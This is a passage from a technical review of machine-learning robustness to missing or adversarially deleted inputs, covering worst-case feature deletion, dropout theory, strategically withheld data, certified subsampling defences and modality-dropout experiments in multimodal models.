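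Dekel and Shamir tested the cap on synthetic data. They generated 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features, flipped a fifth of the labels, and added two features that were copies of the resulting labels. A support vector machine made no errors when one copy was missing. With both missing, its error was 47.7%, close to guessing, because it had put nearly all its weight on them. The linear program, prepared for the loss of both, had an error of 22%, compared with a lowest possible error of about 20%.

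The larger experiments of 2009 covered tumour data with 10 features, spam with 57, and two collections of digits with 256 and 784. An opponent deleted features from the test examples. The linear program beat the support vector machine on all four collections. It also beat an improved version of Globerson and Roweis's method on the digits, where neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, and did about as well as that method on the tumour and spam data.

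The digit result also depended on the values given to the pixels. Dekel and colleagues limited the total value an opponent could delete and gave informative pixels higher values, so the opponent could delete fewer of them. When all pixels had the same value, deleting even a few ruined every classifier they compared. A system with two or three sensors has even fewer inputs across which to spread its weight.

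Dense weights also help against random noise. Suppose an opponent picks 100 features to be replaced with random noise between −1 and 1 that averages zero. The noise typically shifts the score by at most about 10C, because the random errors partly cancel. An opponent who also chose the replacement values could shift the score by up to 100C. The theorem for corrupted features covers only the random noise.

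### The exact average over random deletions

Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (*Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, 2014) regard random deletion as more common in practice than a worst-case opponent, so they minimize the average loss over random deletions. For some losses they compute this average exactly, which is equivalent to training on infinitely many corrupted copies of each example. Ordinary dropout approximates the average by drawing new masks at every step.

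Suppose each feature disappears independently with probability q, and the survivors are 1/(1 − q) times their original size, so that every feature keeps its average value. For a linear model with squared error, the average loss on one example is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top \tilde{x} - y)^2\big] = (w^\top x - y)^2 + \frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the damaged input. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty that grows when a few features make large contributions. Take a model that correctly predicts 1, with q = 0.5. If one feature supplies the whole prediction, the penalty is 1. If five features supply 0.2 each, it is 0.2. Random deletion therefore also favours dense weights, without any opponent.

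The formula also shows why dropping single pixels doesn't prepare a model for a missing camera. Suppose 1,000 pixels from one camera each contribute 0.001 to the prediction. If pixels are deleted independently at q = 0.5, the penalty is only 0.001, because about half of them survive each time. If the mask removes the whole camera at once, the pixels' contributions add up before squaring and the penalty is 1, so only this kind of training pushes the model to use other modalities.

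For the exponential loss, the exact average is a product with one factor per feature. The average of the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, has no closed form, so van der Maaten and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it. Computing the bound's gradient takes about ten times as long as computing the gradient of the ordinary logistic loss.

They tested the method on handwritten digits, training on 60,000 complete images and deleting test pixels at random. With half the pixels missing, the method improved performance over the same loss without simulated deletion by 40% for squared error, 47% for exponential loss and 60% for logistic loss. The logistic version also beat Globerson and Roweis's classifier at every deletion rate.

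Van der Maaten and colleagues conclude that preparing for the average case is better than preparing for the worst. Their experiment supports this only for random deletion, since no opponent chose which pixels to remove. The two classifiers also used different losses, and the researchers tuned the drop rate on images with the same share of missing pixels as the test images. Developers of a real system may not know that share in advance.

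Training with random deletion often improved accuracy on complete inputs too. It cut errors by up to 22% in sorting product reviews into positive and negative, with the best drop rates around 0.8 or 0.9. Above 0.9, errors rose steeply. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it lowered the error rate of a logistic classifier from 32.5% to 29.4%, but a classifier trained with squared error improved by only 0.3 percentage points. These inputs had thousands of features, many irrelevant or redundant, so such high drop rates are a poor guide for a model with three modalities.

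### Dropout as the worst random noise

The average over random deletions is also a worst case, but against a much weaker opponent. In Blanchet and colleagues' theorem, this opponent can only multiply the features by random factors that average 1, lie between 0 and 1/(1 − q), and are independent of one another and of the example.

The proof uses convexity. In a generalized linear model, the loss is a convex function of the score, and the score changes linearly with each factor. A convex curve lies below the straight line between its endpoints, so moving probability from the middle of the range to the two ends can only raise the average loss. Once all the probability is at the ends, the factor must equal 0 with probability q and 1/(1 − q) with probability 1 − q to have an average of 1, which is dropout with rescaling.

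The same noise is worst for all weights, so knowing the model doesn't help this opponent. The proof also works with one factor per modality, since the score is linear in those factors too. The proof doesn't cover deep networks in general, because their loss may not be convex in the input. Blanchet and colleagues extend the result only to certain networks with a single hidden layer, with dropout applied to the hidden units.

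An opponent who sees each feature's contribution to an example can do far more harm than noise with the same range of factors. In the five-feature example with q = 0.2, the permitted noise leaves the average margin at 2.1. The opponent would set the first four factors to 0 and raise the fifth, which counts against the correct label, to 1.25. The margin would fall to −0.375, making the prediction wrong. Each factor could still average 1 over the whole dataset if the opponent deleted each feature in the 20% of examples that depend on it most and multiplied it by 1.25 in the rest.

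Ordinary faults can also break the independence conditions. A power cut removes several sensors at once, and a camera that fails in the cold may do so mostly on icy roads. In both cases the average loss can exceed the dropout loss, even if each sensor fails no more often than in training.

The theorem is also of little help in choosing how often to drop inputs. It bounds the loss on new data only if their distribution is a multiplied version of the training sample, which Blanchet and colleagues say is generally not true. They instead recommend a drop rate proportional to 1/√n for n training examples. With a suitable constant, the training loss then exceeds the true loss with a chosen probability, such as 95%, when n is large. This rate guards against overfitting and approaches zero as n grows, but the risk of a broken sensor doesn't fall with more training data.

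### People who hide unfavourable results

Sometimes the person a model is classifying decides what is missing. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of American college applicants, who may submit an SAT score, an ACT score, or both. A college can't tell whether an applicant who submits one score took only one test or is hiding a bad result. If it could expect complete data from everyone, it could reject incomplete applications.

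Suppose each score is high or low, and past records show that applicants with only a high ACT score usually do well. A college that ignores the possibility of applicants hiding scores would accept them. Anyone with a low SAT score and a high ACT score would then hide the SAT score and get in too. In the example by Krishnaswamy and colleagues, the best rule that accounts for this accepts only applicants with a high SAT score. It rejects honest applicants who have a high ACT score and never took the SAT.

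Modality dropout can create the same incentive. An ideally trained model makes the best prediction it can from the remaining inputs, as if the missing ones had been removed at random. An applicant with one bad result would therefore often do better by withholding it.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if hiding features never helps:

$$f(x) \ge f(x') \quad \text{whenever } x' \text{ is } x \text{ with some features hidden}$$

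where 1 means acceptance and 0 rejection. Restricting the search to truthful classifiers costs nothing. If people respond to any classifier by hiding whatever helps them, a truthful one exists that gives everyone the same outcome.

They propose three ways to build such a classifier. The first lists every possible input and finds the best division into accepted and rejected inputs, subject to the condition above. It is optimal when the true distribution is known, but it generalises poorly when there are many features. The second trains several classifiers, each requiring a particular set of features, and accepts an applicant if any of them does, so reporting more features can only give the applicant more chances to be accepted. The third is a logistic regression in which all features and weights are at least zero and a missing feature counts as zero, so hiding a feature can't raise the score.

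The tests used four sets of credit applications, with 20% of the values removed at random to imitate innocent gaps. Simulated applicants who knew the classifier then hid any values whose absence improved their result. Half of the applications in each set deserved approval, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table compares the third method with an ordinary logistic regression that fills gaps with the average or most common value. Both used all the features, with numerical values grouped into ranges.

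| Data | Ordinary, nothing withheld | Ordinary, features withheld | Truthful, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

The truthful classifier lost between 0.4 and 3 percentage points when everyone was honest and gained between 8 and 27 when people withheld values. It had no advantage on the Polish data with only four features, not sorted into ranges, where the ordinary method reached 66.0% under withholding and the best truthful one reached 65.9%. The filled-in values in that case counted against the applicant, so people had little reason to hide anything.

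### A certificate from voting over subsamples

For a linear model, sorting the features' contributions shows whether any deletion of K features could change a given prediction. Large neural networks have no such simple test, but voting over randomly reduced inputs can certify their predictions. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) describes this kind of voting as the basis of state-of-the-art certified defences and traces it to a 1998 method that combined predictions from random subsets of features.

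Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, adapted the approach to several modalities. Their opponent may change up to $r_i$ elements of modality i in any way, where an element might be a pixel or a short piece of audio. The defence works as follows:

1. Draw $k_i$ of the $n_i$ elements of each modality at random and remove the rest.
2. Classify what is left.
3. Repeat this many times and output the class with the most votes.

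The probability that a subsample contains no altered element is

$$\rho = \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

Votes from those subsamples can't change. At worst, the remaining share of the votes, 1 − ρ, moves from the leading class to the runner-up. If their true shares are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the prediction is safe when

$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1-\rho)$$

apart from a small rounding correction. Since nobody can count the votes over all possible subsamples, Wang and colleagues estimate the shares from 100 draws. The certificate therefore holds with 99.9% confidence.

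Random removal during training gives no such certificate, because the finished model reads the whole input at once. A network could be right on every reduced training example and still change its answer when one pixel takes a value not seen in training. With voting, that pixel can affect only the votes from subsamples that contain it. If each subsample contains five of 108 video frames, a single altered frame can affect only 4.6% of the votes.

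The proof holds for any model, but training affects how much the vote can certify. Wang and colleagues found that models trained in the usual way were inaccurate on such sparse inputs, so they trained on examples that kept at most 5% of the elements. This training makes the votes more accurate and more often unanimous.

They tested the method on recognising emotions from video. It drew 5 of the 108 image frames and 1,000 of the 79,380 audio frames. When an opponent could change eight frames of each kind, more than 40% of the test clips had a correct and certified prediction. Randomised ablation, an earlier method that draws from all elements as one pool, certified none. Applying the formula to ten frames of each kind shows how the type of attack affects the required lead.

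| Attack on ten frames of each kind | Lead needed, in percentage points | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 93 | 0% |
| Add | 78 | over 40% |
| Delete | 46 | over 60% |

The winning class needs only half as large a lead in the vote to withstand deleted inputs as it does to withstand changed ones, because deletion removes some of the possible subsamples but can't turn any of them into a vote for another class.

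The zeros are partly due to the small number of draws. Even a unanimous result from 100 draws shows only that the leading class has a true share of at least 93%, so its lead could be as low as 87 points. That is too low to certify ten changed frames, which takes 93 points, or eight with the pooled method, which takes 92. More draws might certify some of these clips, but would require running the model more often. With the same subsample sizes, however, no number of draws could certify more than 11 changed frames of each kind.

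Wang and colleagues also tested road detection from a colour image and a depth image, and their method again beat the pooled one. They found that it helps to draw fewer elements from the modality an attacker can alter more easily, as long as accuracy without an attack doesn't fall.

The certificate doesn't cover a modality that is entirely missing or altered, because every subsample is then damaged and ρ is zero. The same counting can work if each vote comes from a whole modality, provided there are at least three, so that the intact ones can outvote the altered one.

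Voting of either kind works less well when the answer depends on a combination of inputs. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tested subsampling on 100 hateful memes whose meaning depends on the picture and the text together. A safety detector flagged all 100 when given the complete inputs. When subsampling kept half of each modality, the average share of votes for "unsafe" was 12%, and none of the memes could be certified. If recognising a meme requires one particular word and one particular part of the picture, both survive in only a quarter of such subsamples. Training on subsamples might help the detector make better use of what remains, but it can't restore the missing word or part of the picture. The paper's own method adds noise to the image instead of deleting parts of it, and it certified some of these memes.

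## Experiments on modality dropout with missing and complete inputs

When one input is missing, a model trained only on complete inputs can do worse than a model that never used that input. In October 2026 Sui and colleagues found this in all 27 cases they tried. They trained nine kinds of classifier on three tasks that combine text and images: recognising hateful memes, judging whether a sentence is true of a picture (the SNLI-VE dataset), and classifying chest X-rays with their written reports (IU-XRay). They scored each model with both inputs and again with the image removed, and trained a copy of each network on text alone for comparison. They used the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number from 0 to 100.

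| Task and model | Trained and tested on both | Trained and tested on text | Trained on both, tested on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-VE, cross-attention fusion | 86.6 | 81.9 | 66.4 |
| SNLI-VE, BLIP-2 (a vision-language model) | 81.7 | 77.5 | 70.6 |
| Hateful memes, cross-attention fusion | 68.8 | 68.4 | 57.6 |
| IU-XRay, concatenation | 86.4 | 81.9 | 80.7 |
| Average of all 27 | 76.7 | 75.3 | 72.0 |

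Removing the image lowered scores by 4.7 points on average, but the text-only models scored 1.4 points below the models that had both inputs. The other 3.3 points, about 70% of the loss, therefore came from training on both inputs, not from the missing information.

This avoidable loss averaged 6.9 points on SNLI-VE and 1.5 on the other two tasks. In 11 of the 27 cases it was below one point, often no larger than the variation between training runs. Networks that let text and images interact closely, as cross-attention does, tended to lose most. The avoidable loss also appeared when Sui and colleagues removed the text instead. In the three cases they tried, an image-only model beat the two-input model by 1.7 to 4.3 points. On multiple-choice questions about pictures, the two-input model's accuracy was 50.8% with both inputs and 38.9% without the picture, compared with 47.2% for a text-only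 model.

### The proposed cause

Sui and colleagues attribute the loss to the layers where text and images interact. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. A singular value decomposition writes W as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are input directions, ordered by how strongly the layer responds to them. They compared the leading directions in the two-input model with those in the text-only model by computing the angles between them:

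$$\theta_i = \arccos\, \sigma_i\big(V_{both}^\top V_{text}\big)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the i-th singular value of the product. If every angle is zero, both layers respond most strongly to the same kinds of input. Over the 27 cases, the average angle had a correlation of 0.91 with the points lost when the image was removed, once they had adjusted for differences in scale between families of models. In the case with the largest loss, the average angle was 16° in one cross-attention layer and under 2° in the final classifier.

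To test for a causal effect, they rotated the eight leading directions of that cross-attention layer three quarters of the way back towards the text-only model. The score without images rose from 66.4 to 74.4, and the score with both inputs barely changed, from 86.6 to 86.5.

This supports the explanation but leaves two results unexplained. The same kind of edit did nothing for BLIP-2 on SNLI-VE, although that model lost 11 points without images. When Sui and colleagues moved the eight directions along a straight line instead of a curve, the score reached only 66.8. By their formulas, the two edits would move a direction that had turned by 16° back by 12.00° and 12.02°, and even at 90° they would differ by only about 4°. Such a small difference in angle can hardly explain a difference of 7.6 points, so something besides the rotation may be involved.

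A simpler remedy is to train the model with the image missing some of the time. Sui and colleagues did this without any randomness, by computing two losses for every example:

$$L = L_{both} + 0.5\,L_{text}$$

This is proportional to the average loss of modality dropout that removes the image from one example in three. The table gives the results on SNLI-VE.

| Model | Text only, before and after | Both inputs, before and after | Separate text-only model |
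|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention fusion | 66.4 → 79.9 | 86.6 → 85.7 | 81.9 |
| CLIP-style, averaged features | 74.2 → 76.3 | 76.6 → 75.2 | 76.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 70.6 → 75.1 | 81.7 → 81.2 | 77.5 |

Training with modality dropout recovered between 64% and 91% of the avoidable loss, but it lowered the score on complete inputs by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

### How the drop rate changes the result

Raising the drop rate usually increases both the benefit and the harm of dropout. In *AffectVerse*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried three rates in a model that recognises emotions from video, sound and text. The model is an existing language model, Qwen2.5-Omni, with an added module that predicts how the video and sound will continue and passes the language model a short summary. Dropout inside this module removes either the sound or the video from a share p of the training examples.

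Without dropout, the model had its best scores on complete inputs but lost 5.12 points when a modality was missing. A rate of 0.15 cost 0.57 points on complete inputs and cut the gap by 63%. A rate of 0.30 cost 1.95 points and left a gap of 0.66. If the costs and gaps are averages over the same tests, they also give the score with missing inputs:

| Drop rate | Complete inputs | Gap between complete and missing | Missing inputs |
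|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.12 | −5.12 |
| 0.15 | −0.57 | 1.89 | −2.46 |
| 0.30 | −1.95 | 0.66 | −2.61 |

Scores are in points relative to the score of the model without dropout on complete inputs. Doubling the dropout rate to 0.30 did not improve the score on missing inputs. The gap between complete and missing inputs narrowed only because the score on complete inputs fell. Zhao and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training runs, so the difference of 0.15 points in the last column may be noise. Even so, the result is a reason to compare the scores themselves and not just the gaps.

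This drawback did not appear in a test on people doing everyday tasks. In *PULSE*, Liang, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers as they tidied a desk, packed luggage or made coffee, and trained a network to tell eight such activities apart. The network used four modalities: body motion from optical markers, muscle signals from the forearm, eye tracking and inertial sensors on the hands. They trained versions without modality dropout and with a dropout rate of 0.3, and replaced missing modalities with zeros. They divided 33 volunteers into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the others, with three training runs each time. The table gives the average F1 score over the eight activities, on a scale from 0 to 1.

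| Inputs at test time | No dropout | Drop rate 0.3 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.31 |
| No body motion | 0.282 | 0.338 | 0.04 |
| No muscle signals | 0.469 | 0.466 | 0.78 |
| No eye tracking | 0.452 | 0.453 | 0.98 |
| No inertial sensors | 0.364 | 0.438 | 0.09 |
| Body motion only | 0.347 | 0.394 | 0.19 |
| Muscle signals only | 0.115 | 0.153 | 0.04 |
| Inertial sensors only | 0.271 | 0.318 | 0.15 |

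The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if dropout had no effect. Only two of the seven tests with missing inputs have p-values below the usual limit of 0.05, and neither is below the limit of about 0.007 set by a standard correction for seven tests. One of the two results also has little practical use, because guessing among eight activities would score about 0.13.

The PULSE result on complete inputs is uncertain too. PULSE found no significant loss, but with only five groups, a difference of 0.019 and a p-value of 0.31 give a 95% confidence interval from a loss of roughly 0.03 to a gain of roughly 0.06. That interval includes a loss as large as the one in *AffectVerse* at a dropout rate of 0.30, which was 1.95 points out of 100, or 0.0195 on this scale.

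Liang and colleagues repeated the test with finger pressure as a fifth modality, on the 192 recordings that included it. Scores were higher with dropout for all ten combinations of inputs. The complete-input score rose from 0.393 to 0.408, and the largest gain, from 0.275 to 0.374, came when body motion was missing. These comparisons have no p-values, and they aren't independent because they use the same recordings.

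Modality dropout probably lowers performance on complete inputs less in PULSE. In a related comparison, a network that used only body motion scored 0.449, while the best combination of body motion, muscle signals and inertial sensors scored 0.438. If the additional inputs contribute so little, a model loses little by relying on them less. The dataset is also small, with 282 annotated recordings, so dropout may have reduced overfitting.

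The drop rates in the two studies also don't mean the same thing. A rate of 0.30 in *AffectVerse* leaves 70% of examples complete, while a rate of 0.3 in PULSE leaves only 24% complete if each of its four modalities is dropped independently.

### Dropping video frames in speech recognition

In 2024, Dai, Chen and colleagues proposed an explanation for why modality dropout can reduce accuracy on complete inputs, in *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*. They worked on speech recognition that uses both sound and lip movements. Their recordings came from homes in China where several people chatted with the television on, and 49% of the speech in the test set overlapped. Lip movements help most in such conditions, but a camera may lose frames because of a slow network or lose sight of the lips when a speaker turns away.

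Their version of dropout replaces some or all of the video frames with zeros and leaves the sound intact. They measured the character error rate, the percentage of characters the system gets wrong, with different shares of the video missing.

| Training | 0% missing | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 |
| Sound and video, no dropout | 21.14 | 23.77 | 25.57 | 25.87 | 26.65 |
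| Dropout in every example | 23.26 | 23.68 | 24.27 | 24.95 | 25.91 |
| Dropout in half the examples | 21.72 | 22.56 | 23.37 | 24.46 | 25.64 |

Without dropout, the system was worse than the sound-only system once half the frames were missing. Sui and colleagues later found the same failure with text and images. Dropout reduced the errors whenever frames were missing, but it raised them on complete video. Video had lowered the error rate by 4 points, and applying dropout to every example removed more than half of that benefit. Even with dropout, both systems were slightly worse than the sound-only system when there was no video.

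Dai and colleagues suggest that dropping video makes the system rely too much on sound. In their modality bias hypothesis, the information behind a decision consists of a share α specific to sound, β specific to video, and γ common to both. As the drop rate for video rises, α grows and β and γ shrink. In the limit, the system ignores lip movements, so missing video doesn't affect it, but it also gets no benefit from video that is available.

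They tested this by comparing the sound-only system with audio-visual systems trained at drop rates from 0.1 to 0.7. As the drop rate rose, the audio-visual systems' curve of errors against missing frames moved closer to the sound-only system's flat line. Their transcripts also became more like the sound-only transcript. When they treated that transcript as the correct answer, the audio-visual systems differed from it by more than 11% at a drop rate of 0.1 and by 10.2% at 0.7, even with complete video. The systems' internal representations of the same recordings also became more similar as the drop rate rose.

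These comparisons fit the hypothesis, although they don't measure α, β and γ directly. The results with complete video are the strongest evidence, because a system that fully used the lip movements should not become more like one without them.

Their remedy uses a teacher, a copy of the system trained on complete video. A second copy, the student, starts from the teacher's parameters and trains on examples of which half have missing frames. The teacher receives the same examples with the video complete. The student's loss is

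$$L = 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(S_{teacher}, S_{student}) + 0.9\,L_{speech}$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, and the S terms are internal representations converted into distributions. To match the teacher, the student has to make up for missing frames from the sound and the neighbouring frames, and it can't simply stop using video.

The student's error rate was 21.11% on complete video, about the same as the teacher's 21.14%, and 22.78% with half the frames missing. A system with the same starting point and dropout but no teacher had error rates of 21.53% and 23.65%. When Dai and colleagues stopped sound from reaching the student's video branch, its error rates rose to 21.38% and 23.20%, so the student used sound to make up for missing frames.

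With no video at all, the student's error rate was 25.45%, still worse than the sound-only system's. The researchers then added adapters, small sets of extra parameters in the sound branch that the system switches on only when the video is entirely missing. This lowered the error rate to 24.94%. Much of that gain came from adding artificially varied sound recordings to the training data. A smaller adapter reached 25.35% without these recordings and 25.08% with them, so it beat the sound-only system only when they were included.

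### When the bias matters most

The bias does more harm when the sound is poor. In the supplement to *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, Dai and colleagues tested close-range recordings with complete video. The system trained with dropout in every example had an error rate of 17.7%, against 16.9% for the one with a teacher and adapters. They then added babble that was absent from both systems' training data. The error rates were 29.4% and 26.7% with babble as loud as the speech, and 63.8% and 55.7% with louder babble. The difference grew from less than 1 point to about 8, so testing only on recordings without added babble would have greatly understated the harm.

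The supplement also reports limits to the hypothesis. The bias was strong with low-resolution video and noisy sound, but milder on LRS2 and LRS3, two better-quality collections drawn from BBC programmes and TED talks. On these, dropout worked more like data augmentation, which adds variety to the training examples. The effect also depends on which modality is dropped. Earlier work on recognising sentiment had found that dropping text, the dominant input, protected the model against missing text without lowering its original accuracy. Dropping the dominant input makes a model use the inputs it had relied on less, while dropping video in speech recognition strengthens an existing reliance on sound.

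### Scarce training data is a different problem

One earlier result can look like evidence against modality dropout. In *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* (2022), Ma, Ren and colleagues trained a model on Food-101, a collection of food photographs with text, when most of the text was unavailable. The model scored 44.3, much worse than the 65.9 scored by a model trained on images alone.

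In that experiment, the missing text was never available during training. Dropout hides an input for only one training step, and the model may see it in the next pass through the data. Suppose only 1,000 of 10,000 examples have text. The model can learn from only those 1,000 texts, however long it trains. If all 10,000 examples had text, a drop rate of 0.9 would also hide about 9,000 texts in each pass, but after 20 passes the model would have seen about 88% of the 10,000 texts at least once.

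Dropout also lets a trainer choose how many complete examples to keep, while a dataset with scarce text fixes that number in advance. Real gaps may be related to the outcome, as in some medical records, but gaps created by random dropout are not. The result from Ma and colleagues is therefore a reason for caution about training on incomplete datasets, but it doesn't show what happens when a trainer randomly hides part of a complete dataset.

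### Reducing the cost on complete inputs

Nguyen and colleagues showed that, with exactly optimal training, modality dropout need not worsen performance on complete inputs. When it does so in experiments, the cause must therefore be limited data, a network too small to learn every case, or training that stops short of the optimum. The remedies address these limits in different ways.

The simplest way to reduce the harm dropout does on complete inputs is to keep more complete examples in training. In the speech experiments, results on complete video were 2.12 points worse when every training example had missing frames and 0.58 points worse when half did. The system trained with missing frames in half the examples also made fewer errors at every level of missing video, so the heavier dropout had no compensating benefit.

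A progressive schedule starts with little or no dropout and increases it during training, so the model can first learn how the modalities work together and then learn to manage without one. A network called LINet scored 45.2 with such a schedule and 43.2 with static dropout, which keeps the same rate throughout. Dai and colleagues tried a simpler version, training a system on complete video before introducing dropout. Compared with dropout from the start of audio-visual training, this lowered the error rate on complete video from 21.72% to 21.53% but raised it from 25.64% to 25.90% when all the video was missing.

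Conditional methods use different parts of the network for complete and incomplete inputs. The adapters in the speech system, for example, can't affect results on complete inputs when they are switched off. The module in *AffectVerse* also has separate parameters for summarising one modality and two, but the rest of the network is shared, and modality dropout still reduced performance on complete inputs.

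The extreme version of this idea is a separate model for each case. In the speech experiments, switching between the sound-only system and the one trained without dropout would give error rates of 25.13% with no video and 21.14% with complete video. Ordinary dropout was worse in both cases. But with half the video frames missing, dropout in half the examples gave an error rate of 23.37%, better than either separate system. A separate model for every combination also becomes impractical as modalities are added.

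A learned placeholder can be easier than zeros to distinguish from a real input, so the network can respond differently when a modality is missing. But the network can learn a useful placeholder only if training includes examples with that modality missing. The speech and PULSE experiments both used zeros, so we can't tell from them how much of the performance loss a learned placeholder would prevent.

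A model can also be repaired after training. Sui and colleagues applied their rotation to the cross-attention model trained with and without images. Its score on complete inputs rose from 85.7 to 86.5, almost back to the original 86.6, and its score on text alone stayed at about 80. The rotation gave no such benefit for the CLIP-style model or BLIP-2.

### How often an input must be missing for dropout to pay

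A small cost on every complete input can outweigh a large benefit that is rarely needed. Let c be the points lost on complete inputs, g the points gained when a modality is missing, and q the share of inputs with that modality missing. Dropout improves the average result when

$$q > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

The table applies this to the experiments above, with the modality entirely missing in each case.

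| Model and training | Cost c | Gain g | Dropout pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-VE, cross-attention, loss with and without images | 0.94 | 13.57 | 6% |
| SNLI-VE, BLIP-2, same training | 0.53 | 4.41 | 11% |
| SNLI-VE, CLIP-style, same training | 1.40 | 2.16 | 39% |
| *AffectVerse*, rate 0.15 | 0.57 | 2.66 | 18% |
| *AffectVerse*, rate 0.30 | 1.95 | 2.51 | 44% |
| Speech, dropout in half the examples | 0.58 | 1.01 | 36% |
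| Speech, dropout in every example | 2.12 | 0.74 | 74% |

For the speech system with dropout in half the examples, the threshold falls from 36% to 21% if the faulty recordings lose half their frames instead of all of them. The calculation weights errors on complete and incomplete inputs equally. Dropout may be worthwhile at much lower values of q where a wrong answer during a sensor failure is especially dangerous.

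Modality dropout is most likely to reduce performance on complete inputs when the dropped modality supplies information that the others lack, especially if the others are noisy, and when few training examples are complete. The loss was small or undetectable in PULSE, where the extra modalities added little, and milder in speech recognition with clear sound and video. In the noisy speech recordings, it disappeared once a teacher kept the student close to a system trained on complete video, so even there the loss came from the training method and was not necessary for robustness to missing frames.

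## Experiments on dropping the most damaging modality instead of a random one

Random dropout is as likely to remove a modality the model barely uses as one it can't work without. Several recent methods instead choose which whole modalities to remove by how much the model depends on them, much as adversarial training chooses the perturbation that raises the loss most. With three modalities, a trainer can measure the model's score on all seven combinations of available modalities.

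The methods are meant to correct modality dominance, in which the network relies on whichever modality predicts the answer well early in training and learns little from the others.

### Shapley values and drop rates

Nizam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapKO*, measure dominance with the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a team's result among its players. Let v(S) be the model's score when only the modalities in S are present. A modality's Shapley value is the average gain from adding it, taken over every order in which the modalities could arrive. With two modalities there are two orders, so

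$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(1) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(1,2) - v(2)\big]$$

For example, their prostate cancer experiment measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with cancer above one without. A network trained without dropout scored 0.656 from a T2-weighted scan, which shows anatomy, and 0.773 from a diffusion-weighted scan, which shows how freely water moves through tissue. With both scans, it scored 0.777. With neither, the network receives the same input for every patient, so its AUC is 0.5.

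| Scan | Gain if it arrives first | Gain if it arrives second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2-weighted | 0.156 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Diffusion-weighted | 0.273 | 0.121 | 0.197 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.277, the whole gain over guessing. Each is larger than the harm from removing that scan from the pair, because the scans overlap. *SHAPE* (2022) measures overlap with the score v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅), which is −0.152 here; a negative score means that the modalities largely repeat each other. In a linear model scored by its margin, the overlap is zero, and a modality's Shapley value is exactly the margin that Globerson and Roweis's opponent would remove by deleting it. When modalities overlap, their Shapley values can rank them differently from the harm caused by removing each one. For example, two near-identical sensors can both have high Shapley values although losing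 either one does no harm.

ShapKO turns the values into drop rates as follows:

1. Start with the same rate r for all d modalities, chosen so that half of the examples stay complete. For three modalities, r is 0.206.
2. Train at the current rates for a fixed number of passes through the data, 15 in the prostate experiment.
3. Score the network on validation data with every combination of modalities, and compute the Shapley values.
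4. Subtract the smallest value from all of them and divide by the new total, which gives weights $w_m$ that add up to 1.
5. Set each modality's rate to $r\,(w_m d)^{\delta}$, within fixed limits, and return to step 2.

The exponent δ controls how strongly the rates respond. In the prostate experiment it was 0.5, and the rates were limited to between 0.02 and 0.30. The subtraction in step 4 always gives the weakest modality a weight of zero, and so the lowest permitted rate, however close the values are. The experiment's third input was an ADC map, which expresses diffusion as a number at each point. The formulas give rates of 0.02 for the T2-weighted scan, 0.22 for the ADC map and 0.28 for the diffusion-weighted scan when applied to the undropped network's scores.

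Nizam and colleagues compared ShapKO with dropout at a fixed rate. The table gives the average AUC over five splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Inputs at test time | No dropout | Fixed rate | ShapKO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| ADC and diffusion | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.878 |
| T2 and diffusion | 0.777 | 0.824 | 0.855 |
| T2 and ADC | 0.747 | 0.765 | 0.775 |
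| Diffusion only | 0.773 | 0.818 | 0.842 |
| ADC only | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.739 |
| T2 only | 0.656 | 0.685 | 0.663 |

ShapKO did better than the fixed rate on every combination except the hardest, the T2-weighted scan alone. The number of training examples of each combination doesn't readily explain this pattern. At the rates calculated above, about 6% of examples would contain only the T2-weighted scan, against 3% at equal rates, yet the score for that scan alone fell. The score for the diffusion-weighted scan alone rose, though it would appear alone in just 0.3% of examples. The real rates changed during training and may have differed from these. The scores also varied a good deal between folds, with standard deviations from 0.03 to 0.14 for ShapKO, so several of the smaller differences may be noise.

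ShapKO's gains were modest in a second experiment, on predicting cancer patients' survival from four modalities over 15 folds. It matched or beat the fixed dropout rate on most combinations of modalities. On complete inputs, it matched the network trained without modality dropout. In a third experiment, on hospital records, chest X-rays and clinical notes, ShapKO helped most when only one modality was present.

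*Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used Shapley values in training before ShapKO, which Nizam and colleagues believe is the first method to do so. Wei and colleagues calculate the values for each example, scoring a correct prediction as the number of inputs used and a wrong one as zero. Suppose a network recognises a motorcycle from sound alone and from sound and video together, but not from video alone. The Shapley values are then 1.5 for sound and 0.5 for video. Any modality with a value below 1 gets extra training on that example with the other inputs set to zero, which amounts to dropping the dominant modality. Wei and colleagues wanted better predictions from complete inputs and tested only on complete inputs.

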